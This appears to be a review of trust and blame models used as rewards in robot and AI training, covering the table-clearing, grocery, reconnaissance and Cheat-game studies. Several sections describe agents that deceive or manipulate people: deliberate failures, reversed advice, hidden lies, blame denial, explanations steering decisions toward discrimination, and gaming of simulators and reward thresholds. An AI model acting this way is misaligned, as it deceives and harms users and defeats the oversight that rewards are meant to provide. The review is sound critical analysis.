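# Simulated Human Trust and Blame as Reward Signals, and How Far They Can Be Trusted

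## What trust and blame models are and how they become rewards

A trust model is a program or formula that predicts how much a person trusts a machine. A blame model predicts how much people would blame the machine when something goes wrong. Researchers build both because machines that learn by trial and error need a score after each trial, and having people give those scores is slow and expensive.

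The designers of a household robot might want it to learn which chores to attempt and when to leave a job to its owner, while keeping the owner's trust. They would like a trust rating after every move, but the owner would soon tire of giving them, and one household could never supply enough ratings anyway. So the designers pay a few hundred people online to watch clips of the robot succeeding and failing, and to rate their trust after each clip. They then fit a model to these ratings and optimise the robot's behaviour against the model's predictions. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) did roughly this in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, for a robot that clears a table with a human partner. In *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) argue more generally for such substitutes because they save time and money. In some of their simulations,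 each learning agent played 100,000 rounds against a simulated partner, which few laboratories could afford to run with people.

A human model is any program or formula that predicts what a person would feel, judge or do, and that designers use in place of the person.

### Attitudes, actions and ratings

Most robotics papers borrow their definition of trust from John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 described it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does with the agent, such as taking its advice or leaving it to act. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust from reliance because either can occur without the other. For example, an owner with a bad back may think a robot is clumsy and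 still let it carry the dishes.

Most trust models start from rating scales. Chen and colleagues asked each participant four questions, including how much the robot can be counted on to do its job, and averaged the answers into one score from 1 to 7.

Blame is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Blame* (2014) treats it as a response to an agent who has done something wrong or objectionable, and sets aside the merely causal sense in which a hurricane is to blame for a ruined harbour. Some philosophers think this response is a judgement about the agent, and others think it is an emotion such as resentment or anger. A stranger who reads about a robot's mistake and ticks "5 out of 7" on a blame scale has given a judgement. If blame is an emotion, that rating may not be blame at all, and a model fitted to such ratings predicts something milder than what an angry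 owner feels.

The wording of the question matters too. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, separates blame from three other judgements that psychologists have measured as moral judgement: how bad an event is, whether a norm permits an action, and whether an action is morally wrong. Judgements of wrongness apply almost only to intentional acts. A robot that drops a plate presumably didn't intend to, so a designer who asked people "was that wrong?" would be asking a question that hardly fits the case. Blame also applies to accidents. In Malle's path model of blame, which *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) summarises, blame for an unintended outcome depends on whether the agent had a duty to prevent it and the capacity to do so.

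Blame models are often based on answers from vignette studies, in which people read or watch a scenario and answer questions about it, with nothing at stake for them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a typical one. In one version, an AI system tells a human to generate money, and the human decides to do it by hacking banks. In another, they swap roles. Participants put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. By changing one detail at a time, researchers can work out what affects the ratings, and the patterns they find are used to build a blame model.

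### Planning around something nobody can see

Most work on trust-aware robots describes the robot's problem as a Markov decision process. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as which dishes are still on the table. The robot chooses an *action*, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and what the robot and its partner do now. After each step the robot receives a *reward*, a number that designers set so that larger totals mean better behaviour. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. Planning and training both search for the policy with the largest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

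Trust is hard to include in this scheme because no sensor can measure it. In a partially observable Markov decision process, part of the state is hidden, and the robot keeps a probability for each possible value of the hidden part. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to its owner having low or high trust, and that low-trust owners step in on 80% of risky moves and high-trust owners on 20%. If the owner steps in on a risky move, Bayes' rule raises the probability of low trust from 50% to 80%.

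To plan this way, the robot needs two models of the person. A trust dynamics model predicts how trust changes after each success or failure. A trust-behaviour model predicts how a person acts at a given level of trust. The 80% and 20% above come from this second model.

Either kind of model can be very small. In the dynamics model of Chen and colleagues, trust after a move is *a* times trust before it, plus *b*, plus random noise, with a separate *a* and *b* for each kind of outcome. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, model trust with two running totals, one of good experiences and one of bad. Expected trust is the good total divided by the sum of both. If each total is 2, trust is 0.5. A success that adds 1 to the good total raises it to 0.6, while a failure that adds 2 to the bad total lowers it to 0.33. Models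 of this kind are parametric, meaning that a researcher chooses the formula and uses data only to estimate a few coefficients.

A learned model does not assume a fixed form for the relationship between its inputs and a person's response. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained a two-layer neural network to predict whether a person would follow an AI system's recommendation, given the case, the recommendation and the explanation on the screen. Researchers can also simply instruct a large language model to play a person. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses one as a user simulator, a human model that answers an agent over several turns. After each reply, the simulator updates two scores between 0 and 100, one for how upset the user is and one for how willing the user is to engage with or trust the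 other party.

The small formulas are crude, but anyone can read their coefficients and see what they leave out. A prompted language model can react to tone, apology and context, which no two-coefficient formula does. It can also react to a stock phrase or to length in ways people would not, and nobody can list those reactions in advance.

### Where the human model sits

A human model can be used in training as part of the environment, as a term in the reward, or as a simulated rater. These uses carry quite different risks, but people often confuse them, partly because one program can fill several of these roles at once.

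When the human model is part of the environment, it supplies the person's moves, and the reward counts only the task. Chen and colleagues use trust this way. Their robot gets no reward for being trusted, and trust affects its plan only by changing whether the partner intervenes. In the work of Nobandegani and colleagues, a simulated partner accepts or rejects the agent's offers, and the agent's payoff is the money it keeps. Under rewards like these, the best policy lowers trust if doing so produces a better task score.

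When designers do want trust for its own sake, they add it to the reward:

R = R_task + w × predicted trust

or, for blame,

R = R_task − w × predicted blame

The weight w sets how many task points one rating point is worth. Suppose a robot can load either the good glasses, which earns 3 task points and leaves predicted trust at 4, or the pans, which earns 1 task point and leaves it at 5. With w = 1, loading the glasses scores higher, 7 to 6. With w = 3, loading the pans scores higher, 16 to 15. If the human model's trust prediction for the pans is one point too high, that error goes directly into the score, and at w = 3 the robot gives up two task points for trust that never existed. Guo and colleagues use a reward of this form, except that their extra term rewards changes in trust rather than its level. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes a robot for a cheating game and includes trust in both the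 simulated environment and the reward, so a single error in modeling trust could distort both the plan and the score.

A simulated rater goes further and scores whole conversations. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) give a language model a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention, and have it chat with the model in training. The simulator revises an emotion score after every reply, and the final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the entire conversation. A trust score could be used in the same way. Their trained model rose from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark that, by default, used the same simulator as the training. The simulator of Zhu and colleagues also writes the user's side of the conversation, decides when to stop, and supplies the final state from which they compute the reward. Such set-ups have no R_task. The household robot can be judged on whether it broke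 a plate, whatever the trust model predicts, but here the reward depends entirely on the simulator's output.

### What such a reward has to pass

The easiest check is whether the model reproduces the answers researchers fitted it to or, better, similar answers they held back. Li and Yin did this for four decision tasks, each with data from 42 to 80 people. Their networks correctly predicted 65% to 79% of held-back choices, each of which had two options. They call this accuracy reasonable, and it was enough for their purpose, but the networks are far from replicas of a person. Often nobody has fitted a prompted language model to any answers, so comparing it with human ratings requires a separate study.

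A model can pass that check perfectly and still predict only how people fill in a form, while designers usually care about what people do. Behavioural validity is the degree to which stated answers, or a model fitted to them, match behaviour in the real situation. There are good reasons not to assume it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever their attitude to it, and Raees and Papangelis cite recent evidence that trust measures do not show whether people rely on AI when they should. There is the same gap between how people rate blame in a stranger's story and what an owner does after the plate breaks.

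Even a model that matches human behaviour today may stop matching it once a policy has trained against it. For example, there might be a hundred ways of doing the chores, and a trust model whose predictions are off by up to a point in either direction, at random. Averaged over the hundred, the errors cancel and the model looks accurate. Training then selects the way with the highest predicted trust, which is probably one where the model overestimates. The harder training searches, the more of that high prediction is due to error. The only real test is to run the finished policy with people.

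Zhu and colleagues' results show how easily a project can pass the earlier checks and leave this one open. They ranked fifteen existing language models with two simulators and with human judges. The human ranking correlated with the simulators' at 0.82 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then trained two models against one of the simulators. The larger model scored +28.7 with that simulator, above all fifteen existing models. With the other simulator it scored +18.9, behind seven of them, and its gain over its starting point was about 13 points instead of 25. The smaller model kept most of its gain with the other simulator. The team reports simulator and automated benchmark scores for the trained models, but none from the human judges, so the correlations cover only models that had never trained against the simulator. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative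 LLM Assistants* (2026) is, by its own account, the first systematic study of how the choice of a language-model simulator affects the trained assistant's work with people.

### Wrong models and manipulable people

A policy trained on a human model can go bad in two quite different ways.

The model may be wrong. A simulator artefact is a regularity in a simulator's responses that real people do not share, such as forgiving any mistake that comes with three apologies. Simulator exploitation occurs when a policy gains reward from such artefacts, so its score rises in simulation but not with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compares 31 simulators with 451 real users, warns that training may then steer agents away from what users need. Testing the policy on people reveals this failure, because the gains vanish.

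Even an accurate model may teach an agent to manipulate people. In the bargaining simulations of Nobandegani and colleagues, the agent proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither side gets anything if the partner refuses. The agent learned to offer half to a partner in a neutral mood, 60% to one in a bad mood, and 40% to one in a good mood. They did not test it on people. But the simulated partner copies a documented human tendency to accept low offers when cheerful, and a more accurate copy would lead such an agent to make low offers to cheerful people more reliably.

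Li and Yin's study, which tested its method on people, is the clearest demonstration. Its explanations were scores showing how much each feature of a case contributed to the AI system's recommendation. Li and Yin used the fitted network to search for scores that would make a chosen human decision most likely while still supporting the recommendation. One set of target decisions was discriminatory: judge men to be high earners and women low earners, and judge black defendants likely to reoffend and white defendants not. New participants who saw these explanations made measurably more unfair decisions in three of the four tasks, with a marginal effect in the fourth. When the researchers kept the same networks but targeted decisions that were likely to be correct, people's accuracy rose in three of the four tasks.

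Participants rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent or useful than the ordinary ones, and their reported trust did not differ significantly between the two. A reward that included reported trust would not have detected the manipulation.

More and better human data corrects a wrong human model, but it also makes a manipulative policy more effective. Preventing an agent from misusing an accurate human model requires an account of which influence is acceptable, and nobody has a satisfactory one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that methods that treat people's preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing those preferences in ways people may not want. It compares eight definitions of alignment for preferences that can change and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too risk-averse.

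## Trust models fitted to people and tested on people

Chen and colleagues' work on a table-clearing robot is the clearest complete case of fitting a trust model to human ratings, using it to plan a robot's actions, and then testing it on people. They call their model a trust-POMDP, where POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process. The task is small enough to follow from start to finish.

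### The table-clearing robot

Three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass stand on a table. At each step the robot reaches for one of them, and the person either lets it carry on or steps in and moves the object by hand. The team earns these points:

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

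A dropped bottle costs nothing because it is sealed. A broken glass costs more than the 8 points that a perfect run earns.

To fit the model, Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept the data from 222. Participants, who all knew the points, watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to step in, and watched the result. They then answered the four trust questions from Muir's questionnaire, which also asks how predictable the robot is and how well it would cope with similar situations. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in another.

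The trust update is the linear formula from the previous section with Gaussian noise added. It has nine pairs of coefficients, one for each combination of object and outcome. The model treats a questionnaire score as a noisy measurement of the person's real trust. In the fitted model, trust rises after a success, falls after a failure, and stays level or drops slightly when the person steps in. A failure reduces trust more when trust was higher beforehand.

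The rule that links trust to behaviour has two steps. Both use the sigmoid function S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

belief that the robot will succeed = S(γ × trust + η)

chance of letting it carry on = S(belief × points for success + (1 − belief) × points for failure)

The coefficients γ and η are fitted to the data, with one pair per object. Suppose a person is 90% sure that the robot can handle the glass. The sum inside the second formula is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, which gives an 86% chance of letting the robot carry on. At 50% sure, the sum is −3 and the chance is 5%. For a bottle, the sum always lies between 0 and 1, so the chance stays between 50% and 73% however much the person trusts the robot. Taken literally, the formula implies that even a fully trusting person would grab more than a quarter of the water bottles, which seems unlikely.

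Chen and colleagues compared this rule with a simpler one that ignores trust and gives the belief a fixed value for each object. They report the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable each model makes the choices people actually made, where closer to zero is better. It was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without. The trust version has at least three more coefficients, and the Akaike criterion, a common correction for extra coefficients, deducts one point of log-likelihood for each, which removes almost all of the difference. Both models fitted rather poorly, which Chen and colleagues attribute to large differences between people. Participants did step in less often when their trust was higher, most visibly with the glass, so the link is probably real. But adding a person's trust to a model that already included the object the robot was reaching for only slightly improved the prediction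 of that person's next move.

### What happened with people

A model that predicts poorly can still produce a good plan, and Chen and colleagues tested the plan twice. The robot always succeeded in both tests. Participants still filled in the questionnaire, but the robot had no access to their answers and relied on the model's estimate of trust. Under the trust-aware policy, the robot cleared the bottles first and the glass last. Under the baseline policy, planned with the trust-free rule, it cleared the glass first, then the can, then the bottles.

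Teams with the trust-aware robot earned significantly more points, by 0.4 standard deviations among 201 online participants (F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006) and by 1.5 among 20 people who worked with a real robot (F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004). The extra points came from fewer interventions. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With the real robot, they stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can.

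Average trust, however, did not differ significantly between the two policies. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the greater weight of early successes. When someone did let the baseline robot move the glass at the start, their trust jumped. A reward based only on average trust would therefore have been about equal for the two policies, although one clearly worked better.

However, if the chance of an intervention never changes, the order of the objects hardly matters, and the baseline planner put the glass first only because it valued each later reward 1% less than the one before. Chen and colleagues did not test a robot with no trust model and a fixed rule of "easy things first", which would clear the table in much the same order as the trust-aware robot. Their experiments show that starting with the bottles works better than starting with the glass, but not that the robot needs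 a running estimate of anyone's trust to get the benefit.

### Failing on purpose

Real robots drop things, so Chen and colleagues also computed a policy for a robot that breaks the glass 90% of the time. The team loses 7.8 points on average if the person lets this robot handle the glass and nothing if the person steps in, so the best policy gets the person to step in. They let the robot fail deliberately on any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3.

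The resulting policy starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, trust is probably low already, and the robot goes for the glass without any deliberate failures. If the person lets it take the can, trust is probably high, and the robot fails with the bottles on purpose until the person is likely to take over the glass. Dropping a bottle loses at most 0.3 points, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an intervention on the glass by about 4 percentage points. With the original value of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have to be about 13 percentage points.

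For comparison, they computed a policy that maximises trust. It starts with the glass, because trust is lowest at the beginning and the person is most likely to step in, and so seldom sees the robot fail. The robot keeps its good name by having someone else do the job it is bad at. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the performance-maximising policy averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximising policy −1.65. (The published version of the paper gives −1.33 and −1.67, and describes the difference as small, at 0.1 standard deviations.)

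Chen and colleagues did not test any of this on people. The simulated people followed the same model that the planner used, so a policy optimised for points was bound to score at least as well as one optimised for something else. The simulation could show only how large the difference was. The model may also mispredict how people react to deliberate failure. It assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, and its data on failures come from people who had no reason to suspect sabotage. Someone who noticed that the robot could carry a fish can but kept dropping water bottles might well react differently.

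### Asking for help

A robot can also ask a person to take over. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, worked out when it should ask. Their simulated robot takes groceries off shelves while a person watches on a screen and can interrupt to steer the arm with a joystick. A successful pickup earns 3 points, a failed one loses 4, a request for help earns 1, and an interruption earns nothing. The robot succeeds in 97% of easy pickups and 75% of hard ones.

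The model, which treats trust as either low or high, was fitted to the behavior of 33 students over 71 trials each, without any ratings. On hard pickups, people left the robot alone 94% of the time when the model estimated their trust as high, and 43% of the time when it estimated their trust as low. Under the planner's policy, the robot never asks on easy pickups, and asks on hard ones unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73.

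That threshold can be calculated without any planning. A hard attempt is worth 1.25 points on average if nobody interrupts. Allowing for interruptions, it is worth about 1.18 with a high-trust supervisor and 0.54 with a low-trust one. Asking for help is worth 1, so the two options break even when the probability of high trust is 0.73. The robot would therefore behave in practically the same way if it ignored its effect on future trust. It uses trust to predict interruptions and hardly needs to build it up. This is fortunate, because the fitted model's estimate of the chance that a request for help turns low trust into high is imprecise, at 13% with a standard error of 17 percentage points.

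In the test, 18 other people worked with both this policy and a baseline that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the baseline (p = 0.0007). Participants also gave the trust-aware robot higher trust scores afterwards, 50.7 against 44.9 (p = 0.034).

The direction of the result is believable, but the gain is suspiciously large. Each policy faced 20 easy and 20 hard pickups. If the robot's success rates were the same as before, a robot that was never interrupted would score about 81 points on average, only 5 more than the baseline's 76, as estimated from the first experiment's data. Something other than well-timed requests probably accounted for much of the 15-point gap, perhaps luck in the timing of the robot's failures or supervisors interrupting just before the robot would have failed.

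Mangalindan and colleagues also checked whether the hidden quantity in their model actually represents trust, which few such studies do. After each shelf, participants rated their trust from 0 to 10. The median estimate from behaviour rose with the rating along an S-shaped curve, and the team calls the two "isomorphic". That word is too strong, because nobody gave a rating of 0, 1 or 2 and the estimates varied widely at middling ratings. The model's coefficients are also least certain at low trust, which is when the robot is supposed to ask for help.

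A follow-up by two members of the team, *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), added a second task that competed for the person's attention. The trust-based policy had a median score of 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that always attempted the pickup, and there were 16 interruptions rather than 23. Only five people took part, so the study is little more than a check that the method runs.

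### Trust-aware policies of 2025 and 2026

Each of the newer studies closest to this design lacks either the fitting, the model or the test on people.

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, tested a hand-written trust formula on people without fitting it to human data. Their controller drives a car that must repeatedly merge into the lane of the same human driver. The trust term favours manoeuvres that leave the driver sure of what the car will do and, with less weight, expecting it to give way. An opposing influence term favours manoeuvres that keep the driver uncertain and therefore cautious.

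Thirty people drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, for 20 merges against each of three versions of the car. On a scale from 1 to 7, median trust was 5 for the version that pursued only trust, 2 for the one that pursued only influence, and 3 for one that switched between them. The hand-written formula therefore pushed trust in the intended direction, but drivers also learned that the car would give way and increasingly refused to let it in. The switching version held drivers back about as well as the influence-only version, and people trusted it somewhat more, though 3 is below the middle of the scale. Chen and colleagues had found a conflict between trust and performance only in simulation. Here it appeared with real people, and for a different reason, since the car was capable but drivers took advantage of its yielding.

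In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) measured trust by asking participants directly instead of using a trust model. Participants solved 30 problems in a row with advice from an AI system and rated their trust in it after each one. When trust was below 5 out of 10, the assistant added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. This worked for lay people answering science questions and for doctors making diagnoses. It also worked when a real language model gave the advice. In that test, when trust was low or high, people's decisions were 67.8% accurate with the adaptive explanations and 58.4% accurate without them.

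Srinivasan and Thomason then tested whether estimates could replace the trust ratings, which is the purpose of a trust model. Five estimators, ranging from a running average of the assistant's recent accuracy to a fitted regression, predicted trust from the history of the interaction. On new sessions, their correlation with reported trust was between 0.25 and 0.51. For both low and high trust, every estimator had an F1 score of 0.5 or less. F1 combines missed cases with false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The researchers did not run the adaptive assistant on these estimates, but with detectors this poor it would often have given the wrong kind of explanation, or none. Their results support adapting to trust but cast doubt on simple models as a source of the trust signal.

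Other teams have fitted a trust model but not yet tested a policy based on it. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) predicts from body language which of two robot movements a person would trust more in a chemistry task. It leaves using these predictions to control the robot for future work. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, modelled how trust changes when a hospital delivery robot fails and then sends a message. In their model, high trust stayed high with probability 0.88 if the robot denied responsibility, 0.83 if it gave a short explanation, 0.74 if it gave a long explanation, and 0.67 if it apologised and made a promise. If trust was already low, only the long explanation and the apology with a promise had a chance of restoring it, and that chance was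 small.

The data come from 16 people, so the exact order means little. But a policy rewarded for the trust predicted from these numbers would have the robot deny the mistake to a trusting user, whether or not the denial was true. The team advises against denials that deceive people or shift blame away from a robot at fault. The fitted model doesn't include that advice, so a designer would have to add it separately.

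Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, ran a contextual bandit on records from three earlier experiments and recruited no participants of their own. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that chooses among several options based on the current situation and uses the resulting reward to improve later choices, on the assumption that a choice does not affect what comes next. Theirs recommends whether to follow the person's opinion or the AI system's. In the earlier experiments, 1,169 people predicted the outcomes of speed dates, 1,096 people judged whether released defendants would break the terms of their release, and 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions from videos.

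On the endoscopy records, the best of three algorithms scored about 7,858 points and the worst about 4,380, compared with 5,979 for the doctors working with their AI system. A different algorithm scored highest on each set of records. More importantly, no doctor ever saw the algorithms' recommendations. The scores assume that people would always follow them, but whether people follow advice is what a trust model is supposed to predict. "Trust" in this work also means observed reliance, so the work doesn't estimate people's attitudes.

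### The same task each time

A trust model can help a team score more points in the task that supplied its data. Chen and colleagues fitted and tested theirs on the same table, with the same objects and points. They changed the setting from videos to a real robot, and the benefit remained. Changing the task is much harder, because the formulas have coefficients for a bottle, a can and a glass, but none for a plate. The grocery model likewise has coefficients only for easy and hard pickups from a shelf.

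Chen and colleagues suggest that a trust model learned on one task may transfer to a related one, but they leave the question to future work, and it remains open in the work on later policies. Until someone answers it, the designers of a household robot would have to collect new data for every chore, and the main reason for building a trust model was to avoid doing that.

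## Simulation studies of trust rewards and wrong trust models

Simulated people cost almost nothing to recruit, so researchers have tried more kinds of trust reward on them than on real people. A simulation can show what a policy does if the simulation's assumptions about people hold, and how much the result changes when those assumptions change, but it cannot show that people behave as assumed. Most work on trust rewards uses only simulation, although a few teams have tested parts of their models on people.

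### The Beta trust model

Most of these simulations use the running-totals formula from the first section, which comes from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020). If *a* is the good total and *b* is the bad total, expected trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The formula is named after the Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 that has this mean. A failure usually adds more to *b* than a success adds to *a*.

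Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, start some of their simulated people at *a* = 100 and *b* = 50, which gives a trust of 100/150, or 0.67. A success adds 10 to *a* and raises trust to 110/160, or 0.69. A failure adds 20 to *b* and lowers trust to 100/170, or 0.59. As the totals grow, each new experience changes trust less, and trust settles at a level that depends on the robot's reliability. With these increments, that level is 0.67 for a robot that is right 80% of the time. A success can also change trust slightly more than a failure does. At *a* = 50 and *b* = 100, a success raises trust by 0.042 and a failure lowers it by 0.039.

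The formula has some support from human data. Guo and Yang tested it on ratings that 39 people gave during 100 trials with simulated drones. To predict one person's ratings, they used the other 38 people's data, the person's first ten ratings, and every tenth rating after that. The formula's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Its predictions were poor for people whose trust swung up and down. Four people almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did.

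### Ignoring the robot or doing the opposite

The Beta model covers only trust dynamics, but a planner also needs a trust-behaviour model. Guo, Shi and Yang compared two such models in a simulated reconnaissance mission, without testing either on people.

A person and a robot search 15 sites. At each site, the robot scans for threats and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear, which takes time to put on. If the person wears gear, the combined penalty for health and time is 61 points if there is a threat and 50 if there is none. Without gear, the penalty is 110 points if there is a threat and 6 if there is none. A recommendation counts as a success if it matches whether there is a threat, whatever the person does.

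In both models, the person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust. In the disuse model, a person who does not follow the advice decides using an earlier, less accurate estimate of the danger. In the reverse-psychology model, that person does the opposite of the advice.

Suppose the robot is sure that a site is safe, and trust is 0.2. If the person uses reverse psychology, an honest recommendation to skip the gear gets the person to skip it only 20% of the time, while a false recommendation to wear it does so 80% of the time, because the person usually does the opposite. The false advice then counts as a failure and lowers trust further, so the trick works even better at the next site.

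A trust of 0.2 is therefore as useful to the robot as a trust of 0.8. The worst level is 0.5, where the person's response is equally likely to go either way. At *a* = *b* = 75, one success raises trust to 0.53 and one failure lowers it to 0.44, so a failure makes the person more predictable than a success does. In the computed policy, the robot starts reversing its advice when trust is still slightly above 0.5, except at the last site, where future trust has no value. The reward counted only health and time, so the robot was not rewarded for deception itself.

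In the disuse model, false advice never helps. Suppose trust is again 0.2, and the person's own judgement is right half the time. The person then chooses correctly 60% of the time with honest advice and 40% with false advice. The difference always equals the level of trust, so the robot does best by being honest and trusted. This result depends on the robot having better information than the person. When Guo and colleagues had the planner treat the person's estimate as correct, low trust became more valuable than high trust, because the robot did better when the person ignored it.

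### The cost of a wrong assumption

Guo and colleagues then simulated 10,000 missions for each combination of planner and person. These are the average scores for an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33:

| Planner's model of people | Reward | Score if people ignore the robot | Score if people do the opposite | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do the opposite | Task only | −809 | −768 | 0.22 |
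| They do the opposite | Task plus trust | −763 | −833 | 0.35 |
| They ignore the robot | Task only | −711 | −878 | 0.48 |
| They ignore the robot | Task plus trust | −713 | −877 | 0.48 |

If people in fact ignore the robot's advice, a planner that predicts they will do the opposite of what it advises scores −809, compared with −711 for one with the correct model. The 98-point difference is about the penalty for two wrong decisions about gear. With an initial trust of 0.67, the same mistake lowers the score by only 16 points, because people follow the advice more often and the two models make the same prediction when they do.

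To stop the manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a trust-seeking term to the reward:

reward at site *k* = task reward + λ(*k*) × (1 if the recommendation is right, 0 if it is wrong)

λ(*k*) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5*k*))

The bonus for honesty improves the mistaken planner's score from −809 to −763, recovering about half of the loss. The bonus is worth 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth, and 0.04 at the fifteenth, so it fails near the end of the mission. When trust is 0.3 and the robot is sure that the last site is safe, false advice saves 18 points on average, far more than the bonus, so the robot goes back to reversing its advice.

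The trust-seeking term also lowers the score by 65 points if people actually do the opposite. On these figures, adding it to the reverse-psychology planner is never the best choice. If the designer thinks a person is more than about 47% likely to do the opposite, the task-only version of that planner has the highest expected score. Below 47%, the planner built on the assumption that people ignore the robot scores best and ends with the most trust. The reverse-psychology assumption causes much of the problem that the trust reward is meant to solve.

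### Limiting what trust can cost

The size of the bonus is also arbitrary. A small one leaves the manipulation in place, and a large one may sacrifice too much of the task. In their 2023 work on reward shaping, Guo and colleagues found a way to set the size from a limit that the designer chooses. They assign each state of trust a number Φ, called its potential, and pay the robot for changes in it:

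trust reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Here γ is the planner's discount factor of 0.9, which makes each later reward count 10% less than the one before. Over a whole mission, the intermediate terms cancel and the total depends only on trust at the start and the end, so the robot cannot gain extra reward by losing trust and winning it back.

The designer also sets ε, the most task points that the policy may give up for trust reward. The best policy under the combined reward gives up task points only if it gains at least as much in trust reward. Guo and colleagues therefore make Φ proportional to *a* and scale it so that the largest possible gain in trust reward is ε.

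They tried this in nearly the same mission, again with a simulated person who does the opposite of what the robot advises when trust is low. With ε = 0, the robot reverses its advice when trust falls below about 0.5. With ε = 30, it stays honest at somewhat lower levels of trust, and with ε = 300, it is honest in most cases. An allowance of 300 is large, since a wrong decision about gear loses less than 50 points.

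The new bonus does not fade over time. In a 15-site mission with ε = 30, a right recommendation would earn about 9 points more than a wrong one at every site, including the last. That is still too little to make the robot give an honest recommendation at the last site if it is sure the site is safe and trust is below about 0.4.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the person being correct. It limits the points lost with a simulated person who does the opposite of what the robot recommends. With real people who ignore the robot, the loss could be larger than ε. Guo and colleagues did not test the method on people.

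### Avoiding discovery

*ToP-ToM* also has a simulated partner who tends to do the opposite of the robot's advice when trust is low. The game is Cheat, in which players lay cards face down and may lie about what they are. The robot knows whether the opponent is lying and advises its partner whether to challenge. The team trained the robot's policies on 8,000 simulated games in which it had given random advice, and compared three rewards. One counted only cards, one always added trust, and the team's proposed reward added trust only when trust was below 0.5.

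| Reward | Right decisions at low trust | Right decisions at high trust | Successful reversed advice, opponent lying | Successful reversed advice, opponent honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random advice) | 53% | 62% | not given | not given |
| Cards only | 73% | 74% | 3,484 | 454 |
| Always adds trust | 54% | 70% | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Adds trust only when low | 42% | 72% | 192 | 1,468 |

The team argues that the last policy strikes the best balance because it rarely uses reversed advice when the opponent is lying. In that situation, the distrustful partner challenges, and the overturned cards expose the robot's false advice. When the opponent is honest, the robot falsely recommends a challenge, the partner holds back, and the cards stay face down. The trust formula changes trust only after a challenge, so this undiscovered deception does not lower it. The policy that supposedly protects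 trust deceives the partner about three times as often when the opponent is honest as the policy trained on cards alone.

Another fault of the proposed reward is that it adds the full value of trust when trust is below 0.5 and nothing when it is above. As trust rises past 0.5, the robot loses a bonus worth about five cards, so it does best by keeping trust just under the threshold. The results suggest that it learned to do so. If the overall accuracies are averages over all decisions, this policy made about 30% of its decisions at low trust, compared with roughly 12% for the policy whose reward always included trust. The team leaves tests with people to future work.

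### What people did in the reconnaissance task

People sometimes use reverse psychology on each other, which is only weak evidence that they use it on robots. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) tested a planner that used the reverse-psychology model and a trust bonus. Each of the 45 participants searched 100 simulated houses, and the Beta model predicted their trust ratings with a typical error of 0.127. The team did not test a version without the bonus or check whether distrustful participants did the opposite of what the robot recommended.

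The same researchers later dropped the assumption in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023). They used a disuse model in which people who ignore the robot usually choose what seems best to them. They argue that this removes the need for a trust bonus as long as the robot and the person weigh health against time in the same way. In a test with 12 students, trust was highest for a robot that learned and adopted each person's priorities.

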